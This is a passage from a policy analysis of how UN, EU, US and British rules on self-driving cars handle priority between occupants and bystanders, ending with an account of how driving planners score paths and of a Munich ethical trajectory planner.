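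Governments have noticed some of these weaknesses. At the October 2026 session in Sydney, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 that lack specific provisions for assessment. Japan raised the problem that when a single AI model does all the driving, investigators can't easily see why it acted as it did.

### Whether UN approval is a way around the EU rule

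Outside the EU, a car approved under Regulation 185 doesn't have to meet the non-subordination rule unless the country has a similar rule of its own. Whether the rule applies inside the EU depends on the type of car.

Private level 3 cars already fall outside the rule, but this mattered less while Regulation 157 kept them on motorways. Under Regulation 185, a manufacturer could seek approval for a level 3 car that drives itself through a town while its owner stays ready to take over. That car would encounter cyclists and pedestrians, and no European rule would forbid it from prioritising its owner's safety over theirs.

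Robotaxis are different because the EU's 2022 regulation covers them. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to bring the UN regulation into its own approval system soon after the regulation's adoption. If the EU accepts a UN approval in place of its own, a robotaxi company could avoid the non-subordination rule by getting UN approval. If the EU also keeps its 2022 requirements, the rule still applies, but vehicles would face a second examination, which the 1958 Agreement exists to prevent.

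The 1998 Agreement, the weaker treaty, lets a party add any provisions it likes when it writes the template into national law, including a rule on whom the car protects. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has already told the forum that its national regulation will contain additional and more detailed provisions.

### Whether a dog is a road user

In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, a non-profit concerned with how new technology treats animals, asked the forum's working party to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The other experts noted that the draft already took animals into account, listing their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the idea again in July, but the forum voted in June on a text that kept the old definition.

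The objection about insects is fairly weak, because a definition can set a minimum size. The EU's parking rules already make manufacturers specify the smallest vulnerable road user that their systems can detect. A more serious difficulty is that the UN rules, including the severity clause, do not rank people above animals. By contrast, the German ethics commission told designers to accept harm to animals if it prevents injury to people, and the Road Traffic Act puts human life first. If a dog were a road user under the UN rules, its injuries would presumably count towards the severity of a crash, and each manufacturer would have to decide how to weigh them against a passenger's.

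In July the proposal returned as an addition to the guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "other road user" would cover people who knowingly use the road and understand its rules, as well as "other sentient entities", such as children and animals, who can't be expected to behave predictably. Children and animals are grouped by how they move, so the definition need not conflict with the German ban on weighing people by age. A car can slow down for a child because the child might run out, without treating that child's life as worth more or less than an adult's.

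The working party forwarded the guidance in September for possible adoption in March 2027. Even if the final version includes the new wording, it won't give animals the legal status that the May amendment would have, because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance explains the regulations "without introducing new obligations".

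## The United States: federal guidance withdrawn and no rule on priority

The United States voted for the UN's non-binding global regulation of June 2026, which doesn't appear to rank occupants against bystanders. American law doesn't either. In September 2016 the federal government asked manufacturers to settle conflicts between the two groups deliberately and in the open, but it dropped the request a year later.

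### What the 2016 policy asked for

NHTSA published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, which was voluntary guidance, on 20 September 2016, ten days before Germany's ethics commission first met. The agency invited each company to send it a letter explaining how the company had dealt with fifteen topics, including cybersecurity, crash protection and "Ethical Considerations".

Like Bonnefon and colleagues, NHTSA recognised that programming "may establish an implicit or inherent decision rule with significant ethical consequences" even if nobody intends one. It therefore said that companies should make these decisions "consciously and intentionally".

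The agency then described two kinds of conflict. In the first, a driver's aims of staying safe, reaching a destination and obeying the law can conflict, as when a double-parked van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a double yellow line. In the second, one person's safety can be "protected only at the cost of the safety of another person". NHTSA's example was the occupants of one car against the occupants of another. It didn't use the harder case of a pedestrian, but it included vulnerable road users among the people companies should listen to. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review extended the example to pedestrians without comment.

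NHTSA proposed no ranking. It wanted the outcome to be "broadly acceptable" and the algorithms to be "developed transparently", with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. This procedure was incomplete because NHTSA didn't explain who would judge what was acceptable or what a company should do if passengers and cyclists disagreed. It also allowed for "settings applied by a human driver or occupant", which is close to the personal ethical setting that Takaguchi and colleagues later favoured.

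NHTSA planned a rule to make the letters compulsory, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed to require them from companies seeking a permit, according to *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance* from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed both ideas. Consumer Reports (2016) supported including ethics and wanted NHTSA to require more reporting. Compulsory letters would have made every company tell a regulator in writing how its cars handled conflicts between people, though some companies would no doubt have given only a general statement about protecting all road users.

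### Twelve topics and an endnote

In September 2017, under a new administration, NHTSA replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which cut the fifteen topics to twelve by dropping ethics, privacy and registration. Ethics appears only in the first endnote, where NHTSA calls privacy and ethics "important elements for entities to deliberate" and refers readers to a website.

The government gave little explanation for dropping the topics. K&L Gates' *The Trump Administration's Automated Vehicles Guidance Hits the Gas Pedal on Innovation* quotes the agency as telling manufacturers that they "remain important and are areas for further discussion and research". NHTSA's press release, *US DOT Releases New Automated Driving Systems Guidance*, refers to revising "unnecessary design elements" without naming any. In a later paperwork filing, NHTSA listed the removal of ethics but gave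 no reason.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which had asked for changes like these, explained them more fully, saying there is no consensus on the right ethical framework for automated driving. This is the think tank's explanation, not the agency's, but it fits NHTSA's description of the remaining twelve topics as the industry's consensus on what matters most.

Keeping ethics on the list would have achieved less after 2017, because NHTSA replaced the letters with a "Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment", which a company may publish but need not send to anyone. The agency also urged states not to turn the guidance into law, as California had been preparing to do. Ethics is not among the six main areas of research on automated driving that NHTSA has described, which include crashworthiness, human factors and cybersecurity.

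### Federal plans up to 2026

When NHTSA (2020) asked for comments on a possible safety framework, it divided automated driving into sensing, perception, planning and control. A rule on whether to put occupants or bystanders first would belong to planning, where the system decides how to respond to other road users. The agency was concerned with how competently the system planned. It thought binding standards might be premature, since a standard that measured the wrong thing could give false confidence and hold back better designs.

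The current federal framework dates from April 2025. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists its three principles: put the safety of existing operations first, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. None of them concerns how to weigh the safety of people inside the car against that of people outside it.

More concrete plans followed in July 2026, when NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first federal performance standards for automated driving, in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links the effort to mishaps. Federal standards must be objective, with repeatable test procedures, so a standard on priority would need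 a pass mark and something like the simulated wall that an EU examiner could move closer to the car.

Another part of the programme adapts old standards to cars without drivers. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists eight such rulemakings, covering ten standards for equipment such as mirrors, windscreen wipers and sun visors.

NHTSA is also rewriting the 2017 guidance one chapter at a time. It has announced chapters on dealings with emergency services, safety management, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The completed chapters will replace the 2017 document, including its endnote on ethics.

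Exemptions give the government more leverage than any of this. A vehicle with no steering wheel can't meet all of the existing standards, so its maker must first get an exemption. NHTSA granted Zoox one for up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. The agency may set any terms it considers appropriate and change them as the technology develops, which makes an exemption resemble European type approval. It could, for example, require Zoox to report the risks to passengers and pedestrians separately, but it mentioned no such term when it announced the exemption.

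The statute doesn't encourage the agency to do so. One of the four grounds for an exemption is an "overall safety level" at least equal to that of ordinary vehicles, another total that doesn't separate passengers from pedestrians. Waymo, which has the largest fleet, doesn't need such an exemption because its cars still have steering wheels.

In January 2026, NHTSA consulted the public on the UN draft. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked about technical merit, conflicts with American standards, effects on innovation and supporting data, but not about whose safety should come first.

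Congress may yet require more through the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), which would have the government set safety standards for automated driving. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes a draft that also required a safety case. A revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), has sections on safety requirements, testing, making equipment inoperative and the security of connected vehicles. None of its section headings mentions priority between people, though a safety case could cover it if the standards required it.

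The bill's prospects are uncertain. A House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026, and The Lobby's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) showed it waiting for the full committee that spring. According to Ogozalek's *Graves* (2026), the House committee responsible had planned a vehicle-safety title for the next big highway bill, but that bill was delayed past the August recess. The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not pass it.

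Briceno (2026) reports in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* that the legislation's sponsors want national standards to override state restrictions. States could therefore lose the power to make their own rules on priority before any federal rule exists.

### Traffic law in California, Arizona and Texas

Usually, NHTSA regulates how vehicles are built and perform, and the states regulate drivers and the use of vehicles on the road. None of the three states where driverless cars are most established has a rule on whether occupants or bystanders take priority.

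California has the most demanding permit system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles licenses testing and deployment, and manufacturers must certify that their cars are designed to obey traffic law. The state's Public Utilities Commission licenses paid rides and requires a plan for passenger safety. It doesn't require one for pedestrians, probably because its job is to protect people who buy a service. Arizona requires much less. A company must state that its car obeys traffic law and can bring itself to a safe stop if something fails, and must give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicle.

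Texas began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026, and officials can suspend a company whose cars endanger the public. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) introduced the law with two recent incidents, in which one Waymo car tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way and another drove into floodwater. The power to suspend could in theory cover cars that protected their passengers by endangering people outside them, but officials would first have to notice the pattern.

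Traffic law settles part of the question. In California and Arizona, a driver, whether human or software, must leave at least three feet when overtaking a cyclist. A car between a lorry and a cyclist can't move closer than that to the cyclist to get further from the lorry. If there isn't enough room, it has to slow down or wait. Texas has no statewide figure and requires only a safe distance. A company still decides how to use any space beyond the minimum, but the three-foot rule limits risk distribution more precisely than anything in the EU's regulation for robotaxis.

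### Whom the body of the car protects

For decades, federal regulators have balanced the safety of occupants and bystanders through rules on the physical design of cars. Since the late 1960s, American standards have required cars to protect their occupants in a crash. In the best-known test, engineers drive a car into a rigid barrier and measure the forces on the heads, chests and thighs of the dummies inside. Other standards cover side impacts and roof strength.

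Congress made front airbags compulsory from the late 1990s. Airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017, according to an NHTSA figure cited in *Statement of Advocates Cathy Chase for Senate Commerce Driving Innovation Hearing*. NHTSA is still adding rules to protect occupants. In early 2025 it required seat-belt warnings for rear seats, although it has since made compliance easier at the industry's request, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

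American regulators have never required cars to pass a comparable test of how badly the bonnet injures a pedestrian's head. NHTSA proposed one in September 2024 and estimated that it would save 67 lives a year. The test would apply to new cars whether a person or a computer drives them. Sidley's review of the July 2026 agenda suggests that the proposal won't move quickly, since the government is giving most work unrelated to automated driving low priority.

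Europe has required such tests since 2005. Laboratories fire artificial legs at the bumper and artificial heads at the bonnet, at 35 to 40 km/h, and the forces must stay below certain limits. Carmakers meet these limits by leaving space between the bonnet and the hard parts of the engine, so the bonnet can give way.

Automatic emergency braking has got further in the United States. NHTSA's 2024 rule requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 miles per hour, day and night, from September 2029. The carmakers' main association sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule. It had complained that cars would brake earlier than drivers expect and be hit from behind by other vehicles. If that is right, the rule shifts some risk from pedestrians to occupants. The added risk to occupants is much less serious than the risk to pedestrians, because people in a car usually survive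 a rear-end collision, while pedestrians hit at 40 miles per hour often die.

### A delivery van with nobody inside

In February 2020 NHTSA gave Nuro an exemption to put up to 2,500 small electric delivery vans, with no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour, on the road each year for two years. Nuro had asked to leave out the mirrors and the windscreen, and to be excused from part of the rule on reversing cameras.

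All of these requirements serve a person inside. Elaine Chao, then transport secretary, said that mirrors and a windscreen no longer made sense for a vehicle like Nuro's. Nuro argued that removing them would help people outside. Without mirrors, it could round off the sides of the van and make it narrower, leaving more room for cyclists, and it could replace the glass with a front panel that absorbs energy when it hits a pedestrian. In an ordinary car, the driver has to see through the windscreen, which limits what designers can do to protect pedestrians.

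The software also gets simpler. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the wall, the danger to the passenger was the only reason not to swerve. With no passenger, the program swerves however close the wall is and whatever weight its designers would have given an occupant. Swerving endangers only the van and the groceries, and Nuro had already promised to put people ahead of those.

No American rule required Nuro to keep that promise. The conditions NHTSA announced covered reporting on the vans' operation and informing the communities where they would drive. Its voluntary 2017 guidance had asked makers of unoccupied vehicles to consider how the vehicles would behave in a crash "given the potential for interactions with vulnerable road users". The statute does give people outside the van some protection. NHTSA granted the exemption on the ground that it would help to develop a low-emission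 vehicle without unreasonably lowering "the safety level of that vehicle", and the safety of a van that carries nobody can only mean the safety of people around it.

Some conflicts remain even when a self-driving vehicle has no occupant. An empty van that swerves away from a cyclist may hit a car with a family in it. Size also matters, because a lorry with an empty cab can weigh thirty times as much as a small van, and everyone it endangers is outside it. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and litigation as driverless lorries move from testing to deployment.

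### Leaving it to companies and courts

In *CEI Submits Comments on New Automated Driving System Federal Guidance*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and its ally the R Street Institute praised NHTSA for cutting "confusing and/or counterproductive elements", ethics among them. People who want the government to stay out have a good argument, because a federal ranking of whom to protect, written in 2016, would have come before there was any real driverless traffic to learn from. A court judges an actual crash on its facts. NHTSA can also step in without a specific rule, because its power to order recalls covers any unreasonable risk to safety, and a car that sacrificed pedestrians to spare its passengers a minor injury would surely count.

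In 2017, *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate*, from the Eno Center for Transportation, a transport think tank, drew a similar lesson from the German ethics commission. It argued that programming an answer to dilemmas would be futile, and that developers should focus on avoiding crashes and leave an independent body to study any unavoidable death afterwards. The advice about crashes is sensible, but the paper overstates what the commission decided, because the commission's rule 9 left room for programming that reduces injuries.

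Not knowing whose safety should come first is a reason not to impose a ranking, but it's a poor reason to remove the 2016 passage, which imposed none. NHTSA had asked companies to choose deliberately and to be open about their choices. That matters more when people disagree, because companies are already deciding how much room their cars leave a cyclist and can't wait for agreement.

Courts would also struggle to detect that kind of choice. Suppose a fleet drives slightly too close to bicycles on millions of trips. A few cyclists get hurt, in different cities and years, and each case looks like an ordinary accident. The policy would show up only in data on the whole fleet. NHTSA collects crash reports from every company, but not the distances cars keep from cyclists when there is no crash.

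The law firm Williams Kastner called the hands-off federal approach of 2016 a missed opportunity because it left manufacturers without an answer to one of their greater liability concerns. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, lists liability and ethics among the issues "not resolved yet" in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Automated Vehicles*.

The NTSB, which investigates crashes for the federal government, cited the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, as evidence that state and federal agencies needed to be involved (*Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, 2021). The main failures were in detection and supervision, not in any rule about whom to save. But Uber had also programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The delay made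 the ride smoother but left less time to stop for a person in the road, and no regulator had asked about it.

The history of the airbag is also a reason not to rely on companies. Congress had to force manufacturers to install a device that protects their own customers. Pedestrians don't choose the car that hits them, so manufacturers have even less commercial reason to protect them. NHTSA can't work out the right balance between occupants and pedestrians from this history, but it could at least start asking companies about it again. The agency's consultation on the new guidance, *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, is open for a year from the summer of 2026, and anyone can use it to request a chapter on ethics.

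## Britain: the standard of a careful and competent driver

Britain plans to authorise each driverless car design before it carries passengers, whereas most driverless cars in the United States need no federal approval. Britain also plans to compare each design's safety with that of "careful and competent human drivers", a phrase from the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act has no rule on whether occupants or bystanders take priority, but the government's draft principles of June 2026 would limit how much a self-driving car may raise the risk to one group of road users while lowering it for others.

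### The company in the driver's place

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road. "Safely" means to an acceptable standard, which the transport secretary must judge with "particular regard" to a Statement of Safety Principles. The statement's two aims are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. The second aim, like the German commission's positive balance of risks, concerns overall safety and doesn't separate car users from pedestrians.

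Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, which answers for how it drives. A person sitting at the wheel while the car drives itself commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The government deals with the company instead. It can order changes that make a repeat less likely, require the company to compensate people, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. (An insurer pays the victim, under an earlier Act.)

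None of these provisions was in force in June 2026. The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement, and the government expects the whole framework to be ready in the second half of 2027.

### What the law expects of a human driver

British criminal law already holds human drivers to this standard. Driving is careless if it falls below what a competent and careful driver would do, and dangerous if it falls far below that. Courts apply the test after the event, as the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* pointed out in June 2025. A few respondents warned that the case law contains no absolute standard.

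Suppose an alert driver, within the speed limit, meets the child and the lorry. If the driver brakes hard and hits the child, a court would almost certainly find no offence. If the driver swerves into the lorry and survives, a conviction is also unlikely, because courts make allowances for people who have only a second to react. No leading case in England or Scotland concerns a driver who had to choose between their own life and a pedestrian's, and neither legal system requires drivers to sacrifice themselves. Both manoeuvres meet the standard, so the standard doesn't help a programmer choose between them.

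The law is stricter about steering at somebody who was out of danger, but it still allows exceptions. In *Willer* (1986), the Court of Appeal in London accepted that a man who drove over a pavement to escape a gang could plead necessity. Later English cases, and *Moss v Howdle* (1997) in Scotland, allow a similar defence to driving offences when the driver reasonably feared death or serious injury and had no better way to avoid it. English law doesn't extend the defence to murder, so a driver who swerves onto the pavement to avoid a lorry and kills someone there might have a defence to dangerous driving, but not to murder if the killing was intentional.

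The defence of necessity is hard to apply to a machine. Under section 44 of the Act, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence for a person in control, assuming that "nothing can be proved" about that person's mental state. This excludes murder, which requires intent, but includes offences such as careless driving, which depend on the quality of the driving. Necessity depends partly on what the driver believed, and the Act doesn't explain how the defence would work for an imaginary driver whose beliefs nobody can prove.

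A company therefore can't be sure whether a car programmed to drive onto the pavement in an emergency would be breaking the law, and it has much less to worry about if the car is programmed to brake and stay in its lane. Manufacturers thus have a reason to prefer braking, and that reason has little to do with who is more likely to die. If a car did swerve and the government found an infraction, it could order the company to prevent similar ones, which would in effect set a policy for every car running that software.

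### From the trolley problem to shares of risk

In a November 2018 consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which review the law for the government, asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, when a car might edge through a crowd of pedestrians, and whether developers should publish their ethics policies. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, in *The next step in legislating for the use of self driving vehicles*, listed the choice between harming one person and harming several among the issues under review.

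By the time of their recommendations in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Commissions were more concerned with how risk is distributed. Pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders had told them that fewer casualties overall would not be enough if some groups ended up worse off. The Commissions agreed that it was important for automated vehicles not to "cause greater risks to particular groups of road users", but they didn't turn this into a test. They wrote that how safe the vehicles should be was "essentially a political question" and left it to the transport secretary, who would have to publish a standard and measure performance against it.

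That was a reasonable way for lawyers to divide the work, and it gave ministers wide discretion. The Commissions reported that nobody in their review had thought the economic benefits of self-driving cars worth an increase in road injuries. But the minimum they recommended, fewer deaths and injuries overall, is also a total, so a car could meet it while putting pedestrians at greater risk.

In August 2022 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, published its advice, *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles*. It treated fairness and explainability, meaning the ability to show why a car acted as it did, as subjects for regulation alongside road safety. The government later included fairness in its draft principles but left out explainability, which it preferred to deal with elsewhere in the framework. The omission makes it harder to learn whose safety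 a car's software put first when the car hit somebody.

### How "no greater risk" became "no disproportionate increase"

While the Act was still a bill, the government promised a principle on equality and fairness. The principle was meant to ensure that automated vehicles would not "adversely impact vulnerable road users", according to a briefing by PACTS (2024), a road safety charity that advises Parliament. The 2025 call for evidence extended the promise to everyone by stating that the overall improvement "should not come at the expense to safety of any groups". It also referred to the Highway Code's hierarchy of road users, which gives the most responsibility to those who can do the most harm.

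The call drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. In its summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport reported that 85% of the 59 who answered the question wanted a fairness principle. Some opponents argued that the UN rules already covered fairness, but those rules don't appear to limit how risk is divided between people.

The draft in the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) has ten principles. Most describe competent driving, such as keeping control and anticipating hazards. Under principle 6, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes minimising risk to occupants and other road users while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Under principle 7, they should be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists and others who are more at risk. The German commission asked for much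 the same in 2017.

The word "disproportionate" weakens the earlier promise, because it implies that a proportionate increase is acceptable. The department repeated in the same document that no group should lose out, but didn't explain the difference. It may have wanted to avoid failing a good system over a tiny rise in one group's figures, which could be due to chance. But the draft doesn't specify what an increase has to be proportionate to.

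In the earlier example, a program saves thirty car users a year but leads to ten more pedestrian deaths. A manufacturer could argue that ten deaths are proportionate to thirty lives saved. A pedestrians' group could reply that any increase is disproportionate when car users' risk has fallen by more than half. The promise of 2025 would have settled the dispute in the pedestrians' favour. The draft allows an overall safety gain to come with a higher risk for pedestrians or cyclists, and the authorities will decide how much higher.

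### Applying the draft to a crash and to a lane

Principle 6 ends with the instruction that, in an emergency, the vehicle "should seek to minimise the potential for harm". If this means adding up everyone's risk with equal weight, the car in the earlier case of the cyclist and the more distant wall should swerve.

No court would convict a human driver for failing to do that. The principle therefore seems to set a higher standard for self-driving cars than for careful and competent human drivers, and a company whose car stayed in its lane could cite the careful and competent standard in its defence. The transport secretary need only have regard to the principles, so neither side could be sure of winning. The draft also omits the German and EU ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Ministers have a general duty to consider equality when they authorise vehicles, but that duty does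 not apply to programmers.

The draft is more helpful on ordinary driving. Under Principle 1, vehicles are to follow the Highway Code as well as traffic law. The Code advises drivers to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph, about 60 centimetres more than California requires. The hierarchy of road users would also apply through the Code, although the draft principles don't mention it by name.

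A human benchmark also allows a self-driving car to protect bystanders less well than it could. One response to the call for evidence stated that courts regard 1.6 seconds as a reasonable time for a human driver to notice a hazard and respond. At 30 mph a car covers about 21 metres in that time, so a driver who hits a child stepping out 21 metres ahead, before braking at all, may be blameless. A car that reacted in half a second could just about stop. If its maker then added a one-second delay to spare passengers from false alarms, as Uber did in its test cars, the car would hit the child but still react sooner than the human. The maker could claim to have met the standard despite putting a smoother ride ahead of the child's safety, though the principle on minimising risk would count against it.

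Several respondents wanted a higher standard for reasons like this. The department chose the lowest level the Act permits, "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, arguing that nobody had defined a higher one and that a stricter British rule than the UN's would delay the safety benefits. The level it chose isn't well defined either. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for motorway systems, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. This resembles Mercedes-Benz's "model drivers" and has the same limitation, since an examiner's skill doesn't determine whom the examiner would save.

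### Finding out who bears the risk

The draft sets no numerical target. The department explained that early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, especially for individual groups of road users. Roughly 400 pedestrians die each year on Britain's roads, where vehicles cover more than 300 billion miles. That is about one pedestrian death per 800 million miles of human driving. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven less than a quarter of that distance without a driver. An authority deciding on a new design therefore can't tell from deaths alone whether it is worse for pedestrians.

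Simulations and near-miss data would show more, particularly if companies had to record how much room their cars leave, but some in the industry called near-miss data impractical. Many respondents asked for figures broken down by type of road user. Nobody could check principle 6 from a single casualty total. The Act requires the government to report every year on how the vehicles perform against the principles, but the department hasn't yet chosen the measures.

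Cities may ask for more than the national draft requires, because a company that wants to run a taxi-like service will also need the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses road danger among the criteria for granting that consent. The industry seems comfortable with the national draft, which ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) called a "strong and sensible foundation".

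### Glasgow and Belfast

The Act's authorisation scheme and the draft principles cover England, Wales and Scotland. In Northern Ireland, many EU vehicle-approval rules still apply under the post-Brexit agreements, and the usual view is that they include Regulation 2022/1426, with its non-subordination rule. The United Kingdom is therefore likely to have two different rules on whom a self-driving car protects.

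A robotaxi that gave its passenger's safety twice the weight of anyone else's in an emergency would break the EU rule that applies in Belfast. It might still be authorised in Glasgow if it drove well enough to make pedestrians safer than they are among human drivers. A robotaxi that habitually moved away from lorries and towards cyclists could be allowed in Belfast but refused in Glasgow, because the EU rule appears to cover only emergencies, while the British draft covers any disproportionate rise in a group's risk, whatever the cause.

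A company could meet both the British and EU rules by giving everyone's safety equal weight in a crash and leaving cyclists enough room the rest of the time. But it might decide that Northern Ireland, with fewer than two million people, isn't worth a second approval. EU approval allows a vehicle onto the market but doesn't by itself permit anyone to run it without a driver, and Northern Ireland has no equivalent of the British authorisation scheme. The EU's stricter rule for emergencies could therefore apply there well before any robotaxis operate.

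For private cars, by contrast, the British principles would cover more than the EU rule. They would apply to every vehicle the government authorises as self-driving, while the EU rule leaves out cars whose owner stays ready to take over, such as the level 3 Mercedes. If an owner took such a car by ferry from Scotland to Belfast, no rule would then govern how it divides risk between the people inside and the people outside.

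## What the driving software does

The planner is the part of an ADS that decides where the car goes next. It receives a picture of the surroundings from the sensors and a forecast of how everyone nearby will move, then generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds. It scores each path, starts along the best one, and repeats this a fraction of a second later. If a company or a law gives occupants or bystanders priority, that priority has to affect which path the planner chooses. University researchers have published several planners in detail. Robotaxi companies disclose much less, so outsiders rely mostly on patents, engineers' remarks and crash figures.

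### Scoring a path

A planner that weighs risks can work out the cost *C* of a path *a* like this:

*C*(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ(*a*) × *h*ᵢ(*a*)

- *i* is one of the people whom the path could affect, inside or outside the car.
- *p*ᵢ(*a*) is the probability that path *a* leads to a crash involving that person.
- *h*ᵢ(*a*) is the injury to expect for that person in such a crash, from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead).
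- *w*ᵢ is the weight that the designers give to that person's safety.
- Σ means that the planner adds up the results for everybody.

The planner picks the path with the lowest penalty. A person's risk is the chance of a collision, *p*, multiplied by the expected injury, *h*. If a path has an 8 in ten million chance of hitting a cyclist, and the expected injury is 0.75, the cyclist's risk is 6 ten-millionths.

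Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. The car can pass close to the cyclist or move towards the lorry. The table gives invented risks in ten-millionths. It leaves out the lorry driver, who is at little risk from a car.

| Path | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Cost with equal weights | Cost if the occupant counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
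| Towards the lorry | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

With equal weights, the car moves towards the lorry. If the occupant counts double, it passes close to the cyclist. When the occupant's weight is *w* and the cyclist's is 1, moving towards the lorry has a cost of 4*w* + 1 and passing close to the cyclist has a cost of *w* + 6. The two are equal when *w* is 5/3, so the choice reverses at an occupant weight of about 1.67.

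The EU's non-subordination rule forbids any occupant weight above 1. A car with an unlawful weight of 1.5 would still move towards the lorry here, as a lawful car would, so nobody could detect the unlawful weight by watching this manoeuvre. Even a weight of 2 might be lawful during ordinary overtaking, since the rule appears to cover only emergencies.

Both risks are negligible on a single trip. But over ten million such passes, a fleet that always kept close to the cyclist would kill, on average, six cyclists and one occupant, while one that always moved towards the lorry would kill, on average, one cyclist and four occupants.

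Real planners also add costs for discomfort and delay, which can favour occupants without changing the weight given to anyone's life. If the designers set the discomfort of steering around the cyclist at 3 ten-millionths, the total for the lorry side rises from 5 to 8, and the car stays close to the cyclist. The formula still counts everyone's life equally, but the cyclist runs six times the risk so that the passenger has a smoother ride.

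### Five principles from Munich

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich present a planner they designed to divide risk fairly among road users. A neural network forecasts where other people will go and estimates the uncertainty of each forecast. The planner uses these forecasts to calculate the probability of a collision on each path the car could take. To estimate harm, the researchers fitted a formula to American crash records. It predicts serious injury from the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle struck, with a separate version for pedestrians and cyclists. It ignores age, gender and damage to property.

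The planner then applies five principles:

- It lowers the average risk of everyone involved.
- It reduces the differences between people's risks.
- It makes the worst injury that anyone might suffer as mild as possible, however unlikely that injury is.
- It counts risk less for people who are responsible for creating it.
- It rejects any path whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum, unless every path does.

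The last principle works as a filter. A car behind a group of cyclists, for example, stays there if overtaking would exceed the maximum. The other four principles go into a single sum:

risk cost = *b* × (average risk − responsibility discount) + *e* × inequality + *m* × worst injury

The weights *b*, *e* and *m* apply to principles, not to people. As long as an acceptable path exists, the planner adds costs for comfort and progress to the risk cost. If no acceptable path exists, it uses only the risk cost, so in an emergency a passenger's comfort can't outweigh a cyclist's safety.

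The principles can disagree. In the example of the cyclist and the lorry, the average risk is 3.5 on the cyclist's side and 2.5 on the lorry's side, and the gap in risk between the two people is 5 on the cyclist's side and 3 on the lorry's. Both measures favour moving towards the lorry. But the principle about the worst injury favours the cyclist's side, because it ignores probability and hitting an oncoming lorry would probably injure the occupant more severely than a passing car would injure the cyclist. The researchers shrink this term with an exponent to keep it from outweighing the others, and whoever sets the exponent influences who bears the risk.

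The responsibility discount can also reverse the choice. If the cyclist has broken a traffic rule and the planner halves the weight of the cyclist's risk, the total weighted risk is 1 + 3 = 4 on the cyclist's side and 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 on the lorry's side. Any discount above 40% reverses the choice. In an emergency, this would be hard to reconcile with the non-subordination rule, which makes no exception for people at fault.

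Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and others constructed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which accounted for only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which didn't account for risk. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

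Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group:

- The self-driving car's own risk was about the same as with the selfish planner, though slightly higher.
- Other road users as a whole had a much lower risk.
- Pedestrians and cyclists gained the most, and they gained more than the car lost. They still had a higher risk than people in vehicles.

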